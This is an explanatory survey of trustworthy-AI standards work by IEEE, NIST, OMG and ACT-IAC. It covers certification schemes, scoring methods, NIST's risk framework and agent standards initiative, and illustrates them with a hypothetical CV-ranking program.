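IEEE's list of AI standards ranges from maps for robots to face recognition. The table lists those most closely related to trustworthiness. IEEE 7003, on bias, also belongs to the same family of standards.

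| Document | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7010 | Measuring effects on human wellbeing | Recommended practice | Published 2020 |
| 7002 | Managing privacy in systems that collect personal data | Standard | Published 2022 |
| 3129 | Robustness tests for image recognition | Standard | Published 2023 |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design of autonomous systems | Standard | Published 2024 |
| 7014 | Emulated empathy: systems that detect or imitate emotion | Standard | Published 2024 |
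| 3168 | Robustness tests for language processing services | Standard | Published 2024 |
| P7022 | Trustworthy generative AI in companies | Standard | Authorised March 2026 |

Of these standards, the two on robustness come closest to a product test. IEEE 3129, for example, has indicators for how well an image recognition service handles corrupted images and deliberate attacks. P7022 will require continuous monitoring and evidence such as versioned test sets and logs. According to IEEE, its scope excludes controls on "multi-step autonomous planning", so, like SC 42's current projects, it will not address most of the problems of AI agents.

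### CertifAIEd: certifying a product's ethics

CertifAIEd, IEEE's certification scheme for AI ethics, covers a particular product, service or system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's management system. CertifAIEd has four suites of criteria, on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four phases of certification. First, the company and an assessor authorised by IEEE agree on what to assess. They then draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks and benefits, which determines the criteria that apply. In the third phase, the company gathers evidence for each criterion, the assessor comments on the evidence, and the company writes a "Case for Ethics" explaining how the product meets the criteria. Finally, a separate certifier reviews the case and decides whether to issue the certificate and the mark.

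The assessor helps the company improve its evidence, so the scheme's independence depends mainly on the certifier. For example, LG AI Research, which became an authorised assessor in 2024, supported the certification of ThinQ ON, a product made by LG Electronics, which belongs to the same corporate group. IEEE's *LG AI Research's 2025 Ethical Priorities* calls ThinQ ON the first AI product in the world to receive the certificate. IEEE carried out its own multi-stage review, but a buyer might reasonably prefer an assessor with no connection to the manufacturer.

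The other holder that IEEE publicises is the City of Vienna, the first city to earn the mark. Vienna was already committed to value-based engineering, and LG had its own assessor, so neither is much evidence of demand from ordinary companies. The number of assessors has grown faster, from 167 in 28 countries in November 2024 (IEEE, 2024) to about 300 on IEEE's public list by July 2026.

Buyers also need to check which credential a mark refers to, since three share the name. Full certification applies to a product. "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" means a licensed assessor has done a basic review, which IEEE says does not meet the requirements for certification. The company pays $499 a year to list such a product and can upgrade to full certification for a one-time $2,999. The third credential, professional certification, goes to a person who has passed an exam, and lasts three years. An employee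 who holds it has shown knowledge of the method, but the employer's products may never have been assessed.

### P8000.1: seven scores

IEEE is trying to produce grades with P8000.1, whereas CertifAIEd gives only a yes or a no. The project grew out of a specification that IEEE announced in November 2024 with VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and two French partners, Positive AI and the research institute IRT SystemX. The specification combined CertifAIEd with Positive AI's framework and with VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022). VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, and the method breaks a broad value down until an assessor has something to check. For example, transparency might lead to a criterion about training data, then to an indicator of how well the maker documents the data's origin, and then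 to the documents themselves.

The 2024 specification graded six principles. P8000.1 adds accountability, which brings its list into line with the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. In its description of the project, IEEE lists a separate score for each:

- accountability
- people's ability to make their own choices and to supervise the system
- robustness and safety
- privacy, including how the organisation manages data
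- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the absence of discrimination
- effects on society and the environment

The working group approved a first draft on 22 April 2026. On 4 June, IEEE approved a revised authorisation under a new title, *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* of AI systems. The scope now includes components as well as complete systems, from development to operation. IEEE intends the standard to support rating services and certification schemes.

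P8000.1 is still a draft, because a working group's approval comes before the ballot. IEEE has not announced a ballot so far. If one opened in early 2027 and took the usual six months to a year or more, IEEE could publish the standard in late 2027 or 2028.

### How the principles affect one another

According to the scope, scoring will account for "interdependencies between these principles". IEEE has not published the rules for this, and the CV-ranking program shows why they matter. A maker that never collects applicants' sex protects their privacy but makes it much harder to test whether the program treats men and women fairly. An assessor who scored the two principles separately could give full marks for privacy without noticing that the same decision had undermined the fairness score.

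Other principles improve or weaken together. Nobody can hold a company to account for something it has not disclosed, so a high accountability score makes little sense alongside a very low transparency score. A scheme could cap the accountability score at the transparency score. It also needs a rule for evidence that supports several principles. Good logs, for example, support transparency, accountability and human oversight, so giving them full credit under all three would raise three scores for one piece of engineering.

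### One score or seven

P8000.1 stops at seven scores, but IEEE and its partners want a trust label for products, and it is tempting for anyone designing a label to combine the scores into one. The usual way is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

Each s is the score for one principle, each w is that principle's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and all the weights are equal. A hiring program that scores 7 on every principle then gets the same overall score, 7, as one that scores 1 on fairness and 8 on the other six principles.

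The result depends on the formula. If the overall score is the lowest of the seven, the programs get 7 and 1. With a geometric mean (multiply the seven scores and take the seventh root), they get 7 and about 5.9. Choosing a formula means deciding how far good privacy can make up for unfairness, which is a moral judgement that testing cannot settle.

There is still a decent case for combining the scores into one number. Neither a town council comparing forty chatbot bids nor a consumer in a shop will study seven separate scores for each product. Without a single number, they will simplify the choice themselves, often by going with the brand they know, whereas a published formula can at least be criticised. A single number also gives companies something simple to compete on, as energy labels do for fridge makers.

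Trustworthiness depends on whose expectations count. A rejected applicant and an employer would choose different weights for the same program, and neither could tell from a single score which weights were used. A reasonable compromise for a label would be to set a minimum score for every principle and make all seven scores available on request. The second program's fairness score of 1 would then disqualify it, whatever its average.

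Even seven scores may not be comparable between countries. P8000.1 is meant partly to let assessors select criteria that suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This answers the old complaint that *Ethically Aligned Design* leaned towards the West, but an 8 for fairness in one country could rest on different criteria from an 8 in another. The fixed list of principles also fits poorly with IEEE 7000, whose Value Leads are supposed to keep such lists away from the team while it looks for values. The shop's app could score well on all seven principles even if customers still waited ten minutes for help.

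## NIST: a voluntary risk framework and drafts for others to standardise

Scoring a hiring program for robustness or fairness requires a way to measure those qualities, and measurement is NIST's main job. The agency began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it still sells samples with precisely known properties, which laboratories use to check their instruments. It also tests software. In its long-running evaluations of face recognition, developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them on images the developers have never seen and publishes the error rates. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported a broader service, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas.

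NIST mostly leaves others to write standards. Under a 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where they can, instead of writing their own. NIST's staff therefore serve on those bodies' committees, do research the committees can use, and publish guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework is its best-known guidance on AI.

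### Seven characteristics and four functions

Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. In the first part, NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including the management of harmful bias

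NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, because a program that cannot pick good recruits is not worth using, however well it protects their privacy. Accountability and transparency apply to all the rest. NIST also distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Transparency is about what happened in the system, and explainability is about how it reached a decision. Interpretability, which is mostly what a rejected applicant wants, is about why it reached that decision, in terms that mean something to the user.

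NIST warns that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict and leaves each organisation to decide how to balance them. It also does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so the framework, like most of SC 42's catalogue, has no thresholds.

The second part, the "Core", organises the work into four functions. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which is a short statement of a result to achieve. The examples in the table apply them to the CV-ranking program.

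| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and a culture of managing risk | 19 | Name the person who can withdraw the program |
| Map | Works out the context and what could go wrong | 18 | Record that the program learned from managers' ratings |
| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks it has found | 22 | Check how well the rankings predict good work |
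| Manage | Decides what to do about them | 13 | Fix the program, limit its use or drop it |

Govern applies throughout the process, while an organisation can apply the other three functions to one system at a time. Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST has published crosswalks between its framework and other documents. But unlike the framework, 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check.

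### One subcategory, down to the suggested actions

Under Measure 2.5, an organisation should demonstrate that the AI system it plans to deploy is "valid and reliable", and document how far the system's results hold outside the conditions in which it was developed.

That is too general to act on, so NIST publishes a companion Playbook with suggested actions for every subcategory. For Measure 2.5, the Playbook suggests that a team first define the conditions under which it will validate the system. The maker of the CV program might choose applications for sales jobs, in English, from one country.

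The team then picks ways to measure three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that the test measures the concept it is supposed to. The CV program is weakest here because it was trained on managers' ratings. Internal validity means that no other factor explains the result. External validity means that the result holds in other settings. The maker should check this before a hospital uses the program to choose nurses.

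Another suggestion is to report how much the results vary. Suppose the maker takes 200 separate pairs of past recruits, and the program ranks the better performer higher in 70% of them. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.70 ± 0.06

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%. A rival that advertises 73% on a test of the same size has not shown that its program is better.

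The remaining suggestions include monitoring for use outside the tested conditions and deciding in advance how to respond. If an employer starts submitting nurses' applications, the program could log the event, warn the employer and send the ranking to a person for review.

This is more concrete than the testing control in ISO/IEC 42001 (A.6.2.4), which names no kinds of validity or statistical methods. The Playbook's weakness is that a company can skip any of it, since NIST describes it as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to complete in full.

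### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST released its generative AI profile on 26 July 2024, under an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The profile covers 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, privacy violations, copyright infringement and the environmental impact of computing. NIST attaches just over 200 suggested actions to the framework's subcategories and labels each action with the risks it addresses.

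Measure 2.5 appears again here, with one action to avoid judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests and another to check the sources and citations in its output. Both help with "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a system states confidently. If the CV program used a language model to summarise each application, it might credit someone with a degree they never took. A good demonstration on five CVs would give little idea of how often that happens, so the maker would need to compare a large sample of summaries with the original applications.

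NIST saved a lot of time on the profile by not holding votes. SC 42's specification on the risks of generative AI was still a committee draft in June 2026, almost two years after NIST published the profile. But no country or company had to agree to NIST's text. The profile is also becoming dated, because NIST wrote it mainly for systems that generate text and images, and it has little on agents that act on their own.

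### A revision that has not appeared

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The framework did not depend on that order and stayed in place, but on 23 July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress, and it seems to have released no public draft by early December, so version 1.0 is still the one to use.

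The deletions need not change much, since a literal reading of the order would leave Measure 2.5 and most of the Core in place. The clearest target is the category Govern 3, which asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. A subcategory on environmental impact might also be removed, although it is not specifically about climate change. "Information integrity", one of the 12 risks in the Generative AI Profile, deals directly with misinformation, but the instruction names only the main framework.

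Deleting a few passages should not take a year, so NIST may be planning a larger rewrite or giving the job low priority. Meanwhile, it has kept building on the existing version. On 7 April 2026, it announced a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water (*AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework's home page).

On 29 September 2026, according to the Department of Commerce, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. A day later, NIST's topic page on AI had the new title *Super intelligence* (2017) but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies continue to write "AI". In NIST's recent drafts, an "SI system" is what NIST used to call an AI system, so the drafts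 do not cover only machines cleverer than people.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The part of NIST that tests advanced AI models began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, MeriTalk reported. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

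Carvao (2025) argued that the first renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The centre's instructions partly support this reading. The Department of Commerce wants it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. But the centre is still responsible for evaluating AI systems and is still part of NIST. A larger group of outside organisations that advises NIST also lost "safety" from its name in May 2026. According to The National (2026), the renamed Artificial Intelligence Consortium has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, so its technical work, at least, appears similar to before.

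The centre's funding and leadership are probably bigger problems than its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lasted only days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

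The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others expect the centre to gain attention and perhaps money.

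NIST still publishes guidance on methods. In early 2026 it consulted on a draft about automated benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare language models. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, aims for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. A second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It covers tests of "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without one.

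### Zero drafts

Since March 2025 NIST has also been trying out a way to feed its work into formal standards. It writes the first text of a possible standard, or "zero draft", in public and then hands it to a standards body, whose members can change anything in it.

According to NIST, the project responds to complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help to write them. Solving both problems at once is difficult because every person added to a committee is another person to convince. The pilot holds the wide consultation before the committee starts work, when anyone can email comments.

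NIST first asks the public which topics matter and what a standard on each should include. For each topic it picks, it publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes an initial draft and revises it over further rounds. It then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

A zero draft can shorten the drafting at ISO but not the rounds of comments and votes, which take most of a year even if nobody changes the text. The text will change, as NIST expects. People who commented by email will have no vote at that stage, so the committee could remove a point that a disability charity got into the zero draft without the charity knowing.

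Other countries may also see a zero draft as an American opening bid, particularly since NIST has orders to help the United States dominate international standards. That concern is reasonable, but NIST's drafting is far more open than the usual process, in which a few experts prepare a proposal that the public never sees.

NIST chose two topics for the pilot, and documentation is further along. In July 2026 NIST released a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, with comments open until 16 September, and said the next version might be the last. In the draft, NIST asks developers to describe their models and datasets to the public, and lists the fields a document should contain and others it could.

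For the CV program, the document on the model might state its purpose, its test results and the jobs it does not suit. The one on the data might explain where the past applications came from and who rated the recruits. A shared template makes it easier to compare suppliers and to notice what one has left out. NIST's draft is narrower than ISO/IEC 12792, SC 42's standard on transparency, but it comes with forms to fill in, though developers can still fill them in badly. Under ISO's rules, "should" marks a recommendation, so a standards body would have to turn some of the fields into requirements before anyone could fail to comply.

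NIST has not said which body will receive the text, and no revised version seems to have come out by early December.

The second topic is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Its draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026. It will give organisations a general way to plan tests around their own objectives, but will not focus on particular test methods. If NIST extends the pilot, it may take up two other topics it set aside: a common map of AI concepts and system designs, and ways to label or trace synthetic content.

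### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

Agents are a gap in the work of both SC 42 and IEEE, and NIST moved early to fill it. On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars.

The first pillar is support for standards that industry writes. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and produce voluntary guidelines for people writing new ones. It will also work to maintain US leadership on agents in international bodies. The second pillar is open protocols, shared rules that let agents from different companies work with each other and with outside services. The National Science Foundation will invest in open-source projects of this kind. The third pillar is research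 on agent security and identity.

A NIST concept paper proposes to explore how existing standards for identity and access could apply to AI agents. Suppose a recruiter's agent logs into a job board and downloads 5,000 CVs. The job board needs to know whose agent it is, whether the recruiter allowed the download and how to cut the agent off. If the agent uses the recruiter's own password, the job board cannot tell from its records whether a person or a program took the files. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that NIST's work could lead to a demonstration project.

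NIST began the initiative mostly by asking for views, with deadlines of 9 March for comments on agent security and 2 April for comments on the concept paper. The security questions covered threats specific to agents, human supervision, testing and how to log what agents do. From April, the centre planned listening sessions with people in finance, health care and education about what stops them from adopting AI. NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead".

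The most relevant publication since then is a draft of 9 November on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The draft classifies attacks on agents and defines the terms, and NIST (2026) intends it to give other standards a common language. Comments are open until 18 December. NIST did not present the draft as a product of the initiative, although it fits the third pillar well.

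Before any of this could become a standard, a guideline on agents would have to come out, a standards body would then have to accept a project based on it, and the project would have to go through drafting and voting. NIST has not yet named such a project in its announcements. An industry group could agree on a protocol much sooner than ISO could publish a standard, which may be one reason protocols have their own pillar.

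The table lists the latest step that NIST has announced on each of its main AI documents.

| Document | Latest step |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Published January 2023; revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile | Published July 2024 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 |
| Automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | First draft; comments closed March 2026 |
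| Public documentation (zero draft) | First draft; comments closed September 2026 |
| Testing and evaluation (zero draft) | Outline |
| Attacks on AI systems, including agents (SP 2400-102) | First draft; comments close December 2026 |
| Uplift tests (SP 2400-801) | First draft; comments close February 2027 |

### Where the framework has practical force

Some state legislators have written NIST's work into law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, a revision by NIST would change the conditions for this defence without a vote by Texas legislators.

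Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, as passed, required companies that use such systems to have a risk management programme. It named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging the programme. Legislators later postponed the act.

No federal rule seems to require agencies or defence contractors to use NIST's AI framework. NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework was also voluntary until a 2017 executive order made federal agencies use it, and defence contractors must follow another NIST publication on protecting sensitive information. A 2023 Senate bill would have required agencies to apply the AI framework, but Congress did not pass it. Agencies and private buyers can still write parts of the framework into contracts.

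Lawyers expect its influence to spread in less formal ways. Pillsbury says that NIST's non-binding frameworks often affect procurement standards and what supervisors expect of banks. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, Crowell & Moring similarly thinks that regulators, agencies and people suing a company could use a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity to test whether the company took enough care. Law firms have a commercial interest in such worries, but the mechanism is plausible because a company would find it awkward to explain after an accident why it ignored free and well-known government guidance.

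In 2024 SIIA, a trade association for software companies, raised the opposite concern about another NIST draft. It feared that legislators would turn recommendations into rules without considering how hard they are to carry out. That worry is reasonable for the Playbook too, since NIST wrote its suggestions for people who could ignore any that did not fit.

### Checking a claim to follow it

A company can read the framework, change nothing and announce that it is "aligned with NIST", and there is no official certification to check the claim against. This looks like a serious defect, since trustworthiness in ISO/IEC's sense has to be verifiable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about a federal executive order on AI, warning against accepting AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

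A general claim to follow NIST's framework means very little, because the framework has no requirements and lets each organisation choose which results to pursue. Its voluntary status is not the cause, since ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary and auditors routinely check compliance with it.

A narrower claim can be informative. If the maker of the CV program says it has carried out Measure 2.5, a buyer can ask for the test conditions, the confidence interval and the list of jobs for which the program hasn't been tested. An outside expert with access to the data could repeat the test. A sensible contract would name the relevant subcategories, specify the evidence the supplier must provide and set the thresholds that NIST leaves open.

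This helps buyers with bargaining power, but rejected applicants have no contract with the supplier and will not see the evidence. Judges in Texas may have an even harder time, because they could have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with some 200 voluntary suggestions. A company that recorded which suggestions it chose, and why, should have a better case than one that copied the headings into a policy.

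NIST's face recognition tests answer the criticism better than anything in the framework. Developers take part voluntarily, but NIST runs the tests itself on data the developers have not seen and publishes the results, so buyers do not have to rely on the developers' claims. CAISI could do the same for advanced AI models, but only if it starts publishing its results again.

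## OMG and ACT-IAC: two smaller efforts from industry groups

OMG and ACT-IAC have produced much less on trustworthy AI than NIST, which has its own staff to write guidance and run tests. Both groups depend on their members for that work. OMG sets standards but has not yet adopted one on trustworthy AI. ACT-IAC advises US federal agencies and does not issue standards, but it has published a way to score the ethics of an AI system.

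### How companies write an OMG specification

OMG specifications start as proposals that companies submit in response to a task force's request. A request usually attracts six to twelve letters of intent, according to OMG's *TF Issues RFP and Evaluates Submissions*, though a specialised subject may attract only one or a few. After submitting a first version, the companies have about four months to revise it and can change as much as they like.

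The companies can also merge their proposals, and they nearly always do, so the task force usually votes on a single combined text instead of choosing between rivals. The companies negotiate the merger among themselves, outside OMG's formal process. Other members can object at the evaluation meetings and vote against the result.

In the letter of intent, a company accepts obligations on commercial availability, access to its intellectual property and continuing support, which take effect only if OMG adopts its submission. In *Artificial Intelligence and OMG Standards*, Baudoin, Johnson and Rivett (2019) add that a specification becomes final only after somebody shows a working implementation. Each member organisation has one vote in the groups it joins, and anyone can download the finished specifications for free.

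This method suits file formats and modelling languages, because companies that want to sell compatible products have a reason to write and use a shared specification. It probably suits trustworthiness less well. A company that sells hiring software gains little by proposing a test that its own product might fail, and the rejected applicants who might want such a test do not submit proposals to OMG.

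### Ethics on the list, interoperability at the top

OMG considered ethics early on. In June 2019, it sent NIST a list of subjects that needed AI standards (OMG, 2019). The list included a "reference architecture for ethical decision-making in AI" and a model for explaining the decisions of neural networks.

OMG announced its AI Platform Task Force on 23 October 2019. *Object Management Group to Develop Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) gives the main aim as interoperability, meaning that models, languages and data from different suppliers should work together. OMG's *Artificial Intelligence Platform Task Force Charter* (2019), from that December, lists nine topics, the last of which combines security, privacy and ethics.

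Two years later the task force took up a topic closer to trustworthy AI. OMG's *2021 Q3 Update* (2021) lists a tentative request for proposals on a "Claims-Argument-Evidence Model for AI", with absence of bias as the example. The maker of the CV-ranking program might claim that the program does not disadvantage women. It would argue that women's share of the top 100 places stays close to their share of qualified applicants, and present the test results for each release as evidence.

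OMG already has a general specification for such cases, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel. A metamodel defines the parts of a document and how they may connect, so that different software tools can read the same file. A tool could then flag a claim with no evidence, but a person would still have to judge whether the evidence was good. The AI version seems to have gone no further, since OMG's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence*, the task force's web page, does not list it among the group's projects.

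In OMG's *Making Neural Networks Portable, and other opportunities for AI standards*, task force co-chair Claude Baudoin defends the focus on interoperability. Baudoin thinks a standard is due when everyone is doing work that gives nobody a competitive advantage, such as converting data between formats. On this view, other organisations should handle risk levels, ethical principles and bias. But Baudoin also complains that NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act sort risks into categories without a technique or language for measuring them. This is slightly unfair to NIST, whose Playbook suggests ways to measure validity, but neither the framework nor the Act gives companies a common format for recording their results.

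OMG's *API4KP*, which became a formal specification in August 2024, is a set of interfaces that connect applications to systems for storing knowledge and reasoning about it. The task force has also worked with an IEEE group, P3123, on AI terminology, and has looked at turning the result into a machine-readable vocabulary. Baudoin hoped to see a standard from that project in 2026.

### Portable neural networks

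The task force's main project is a format for moving a trained neural network from one software platform to another. Each node in a network does a small calculation:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the node's inputs, and the w's are weights learned in training. The node adds the weighted inputs and a constant b, then applies an activation function φ to the total. To move the network to another platform, a developer needs a file that records every weight and constant, each node's function, and how the nodes connect. If the new platform interprets any of these differently, the network may give different answers.

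Two formats for this already exist: ONNX, which the Linux Foundation manages, and NNEF, from the Khronos Group, another industry consortium. Baudoin argues that neither captures everything a network needs to be fully portable, so OMG asked its members to propose something better, under the name Portability and Interoperability of Neural Networks (PINN).

Baudoin's article dates the request to March 2015, which must be a misprint for March 2025. The request's document number is ai/25-03-01, and OMG's numbers begin with the year and month. The task force also did not exist in 2015. In July 2025, OMG's *Object Management Group Issues Request for Proposal for Portability and Interoperability* (2025) described the request as recent and set deadlines of 30 September for letters of intent and 10 November for first submissions.

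OMG received two submissions, and the task force planned to hear about both in December 2025, according to OMG's *Artificial Intelligence PTF Agenda* (2025). One came from Sierra Nevada, an aerospace and defence company, together with Xephor, and the other from Collins, part of the aerospace group RTX. OMG's *Artificial Intelligence PTF Agenda* (2026) for the March meeting lists a revised submission and the entry "Vote to adopt (?)". The *Artificial Intelligence PTF Agenda* (2026) for June lists a status report instead. The Architecture Board votes after the task force, and OMG's *Architecture Board Agenda* (2026) for September does not mention the project.

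OMG does not seem to have adopted the format. Its members had one more meeting in 2026, which the Digital Twin Consortium's *Q4 Member Meeting* (2026) lists for 1 to 5 December. Even if the task force voted in favour there, the proposal would still need the later votes and a round of corrections.

A portable format could help a little with trustworthiness. An outside tester could run a supplier's network with the tester's own tools, and an employer could leave a bad platform without paying to train the network again. But moving a network to another platform would not correct its biases, such as underrating women.

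### Responsible AI and AI risk

OMG has two newer groups that deal with trustworthiness more directly. On 31 October 2024 it announced a joint working group with two related organisations, the Digital Twin Consortium and the Augmented Reality for Enterprise Alliance. (A digital twin is a software model of a physical thing, such as a turbine, that receives data from the real one.) One of the working group's four subgroups is on responsible AI.

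According to OMG's *Object Management Group Announces Cross-Consortia Artificial Intelligence Joint Working Group* (2024), the responsible AI subgroup is meant to examine current standards and develop a "comprehensive framework" for governing AI. It is also meant to produce a toolkit that covers privacy and the origin of data and prepares companies for systems in which several autonomous agents work together.

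Six months later the joint group was still at an early stage. Costa (2025), in *2025-04-28 OMG Cross-Consortia AI Joint Working Group*, thanked members who had volunteered to lead work on use cases and hoped more would join them. The group had scheduled another workshop for December 2025, but OMG does not appear to have published the framework or the toolkit. If published, they will be guidance unless OMG also puts them through its specification process.

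The second group grew out of the AI Platform Task Force. In December 2025 the task force scheduled a workshop on AI risk, with talks on the limitations of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and the difficulties of the EU's AI Act. The last agenda item was whether to work towards a standard "of some sort, perhaps a rating matrix or a decision tree". The options were to form a working group, write a discussion paper, ask the public for information or request proposals. An AI risk working group existed by March 2026 and was still reporting on its status in June. The June agenda also included a session on a possible standard for AI agents.

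OMG had not adopted any specification on AI trustworthiness by the autumn of 2026, and nothing suggests that it did so by early December. Neither its September list of 89 specifications for general platforms nor its November list of 116 for particular industries includes one on trustworthy AI. The first list is incomplete, since it leaves out API4KP, but according to the agendas, the group was still discussing what kind of standard to write.

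The closest entries are general specifications, such as the one for assurance cases. Another, the Pedigree and Provenance Model and Notation, is for tracking where things came from and might be useful for training data. OMG's process can take more than five years. Its *Press Releases* lists the request for proposals for the provenance specification in January 2021, and version 1.0 became formal in September 2026. If the AI risk group requested proposals in early 2027 and took as long, its standard would come out in late 2032.

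### ACT-IAC's ethics index

ACT-IAC's *Ethical Application of AI Framework* (2020) came out on 8 October 2020. It is for organisations that need to decide how much confidence to place in an AI system, and it is built around an index with five components. UWM's *Ethical Application of Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), an entry in a guide for librarians from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, summarises them:

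- Bias: what influences the decisions of the people and organisations behind the system
- Fairness: whether individuals and groups receive inclusive and impartial treatment
- Transparency: how clearly the system can explain how and why it produced a result
- Responsibility: whether people and organisations are accountable for how they use the system and what follows
- Interpretability: whether the results are consistent, meaningful and understandable to many kinds of people

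ACT-IAC uses some of these words in unusual ways. In most writing on AI, "bias" is a fault in the data or the results. ACT-IAC applies the word to the people involved, and one of its indicators is the development team's diversity across nine federally protected classes, such as sex, race and age. A diverse team may well notice problems that others would miss, but its make-up is weak evidence about how the program treats applicants. The indicator would also be awkward for a federal agency to use now, since the White House has told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework.

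ACT-IAC's "transparency" is close to what NIST calls explainability and interpretability. The index has no separate component for accuracy, safety, security or privacy, so it is narrower than NIST's seven characteristics. An agency could give a good score to a program that selected poor recruits but produced clear explanations.

An agency scores each component on "indicators" and "implications." Indicators measure the quality of the system's characteristics and implications measure their impact, according to Jordan Smith, who reported on the paper for MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The component scores produce one overall score between 5 and 250, which the agency should check again over time.

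That range fits five equal components worth 1 to 50 points each. Suppose that an agency considering the CV-ranking program adds up the points, and that a higher total is better. The findings and points in this example are invented.

| Component | What the agency finds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Nearly all the managers who rated past recruits were men | 15 |
| Fairness | Too few qualified women reach the top 100 | 10 |
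| Transparency | The program gives clear reasons for each ranking | 40 |
| Responsibility | A named official can withdraw the program | 45 |
| Interpretability | Recruiters understand the results, which stay the same when a CV's format changes | 40 |
| Total | | 150 |

The program scores above the scale's midpoint of 127.5 even though it treats women badly. Because the component scores are added, a program could have the lowest possible fairness score and still reach 201 out of 250. As with IEEE's seven scores, a minimum for each component would prevent this.

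The points also depend heavily on judgement. One assessor might give the program 10 for fairness and another 20, so comparing two agencies' totals would not mean much. The index is more useful within a single agency. If the same team scores the same program every year and fairness drops from 30 to 10, the team has good reason to investigate, whatever the total.

### The playbook and the primer

ACT-IAC had already published an *AI Playbook*, unrelated to NIST's Playbook, in January 2020. ACT-IAC's playbook divides AI adoption by an agency into five phases, according to UWM's *AI Playbook for the U.S. Federal Government* (2025). The agency first works out whether AI suits the problem, then whether it has the skills, infrastructure and governance to use AI. After that it chooses a product, builds and tests the system, and fits the system into its everyday work.

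Ethics comes up throughout. In the first phase the agency sets ethical boundaries and considers bias from how people think, the culture they work in and the computation itself. Before launch it checks whether users have consented and whether the data represents people of different ages and from different places. It also checks whether the tools for labelling data are easy to use, a sensible precaution because people make more mistakes with bad tools.

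The third paper, *AI Accountability in the US Federal Government – A Primer*, followed on 4 January 2023. It started from the premise that federal guidance did not precisely define AI accountability, which left agencies free to work out what it meant for them. According to MeriTalk, one of its main recommendations is that an agency should know every AI system it uses and be ready to justify or retire each one, as a 2020 executive order already required. Another is that it should consider a "RACI" matrix, a table showing who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform.

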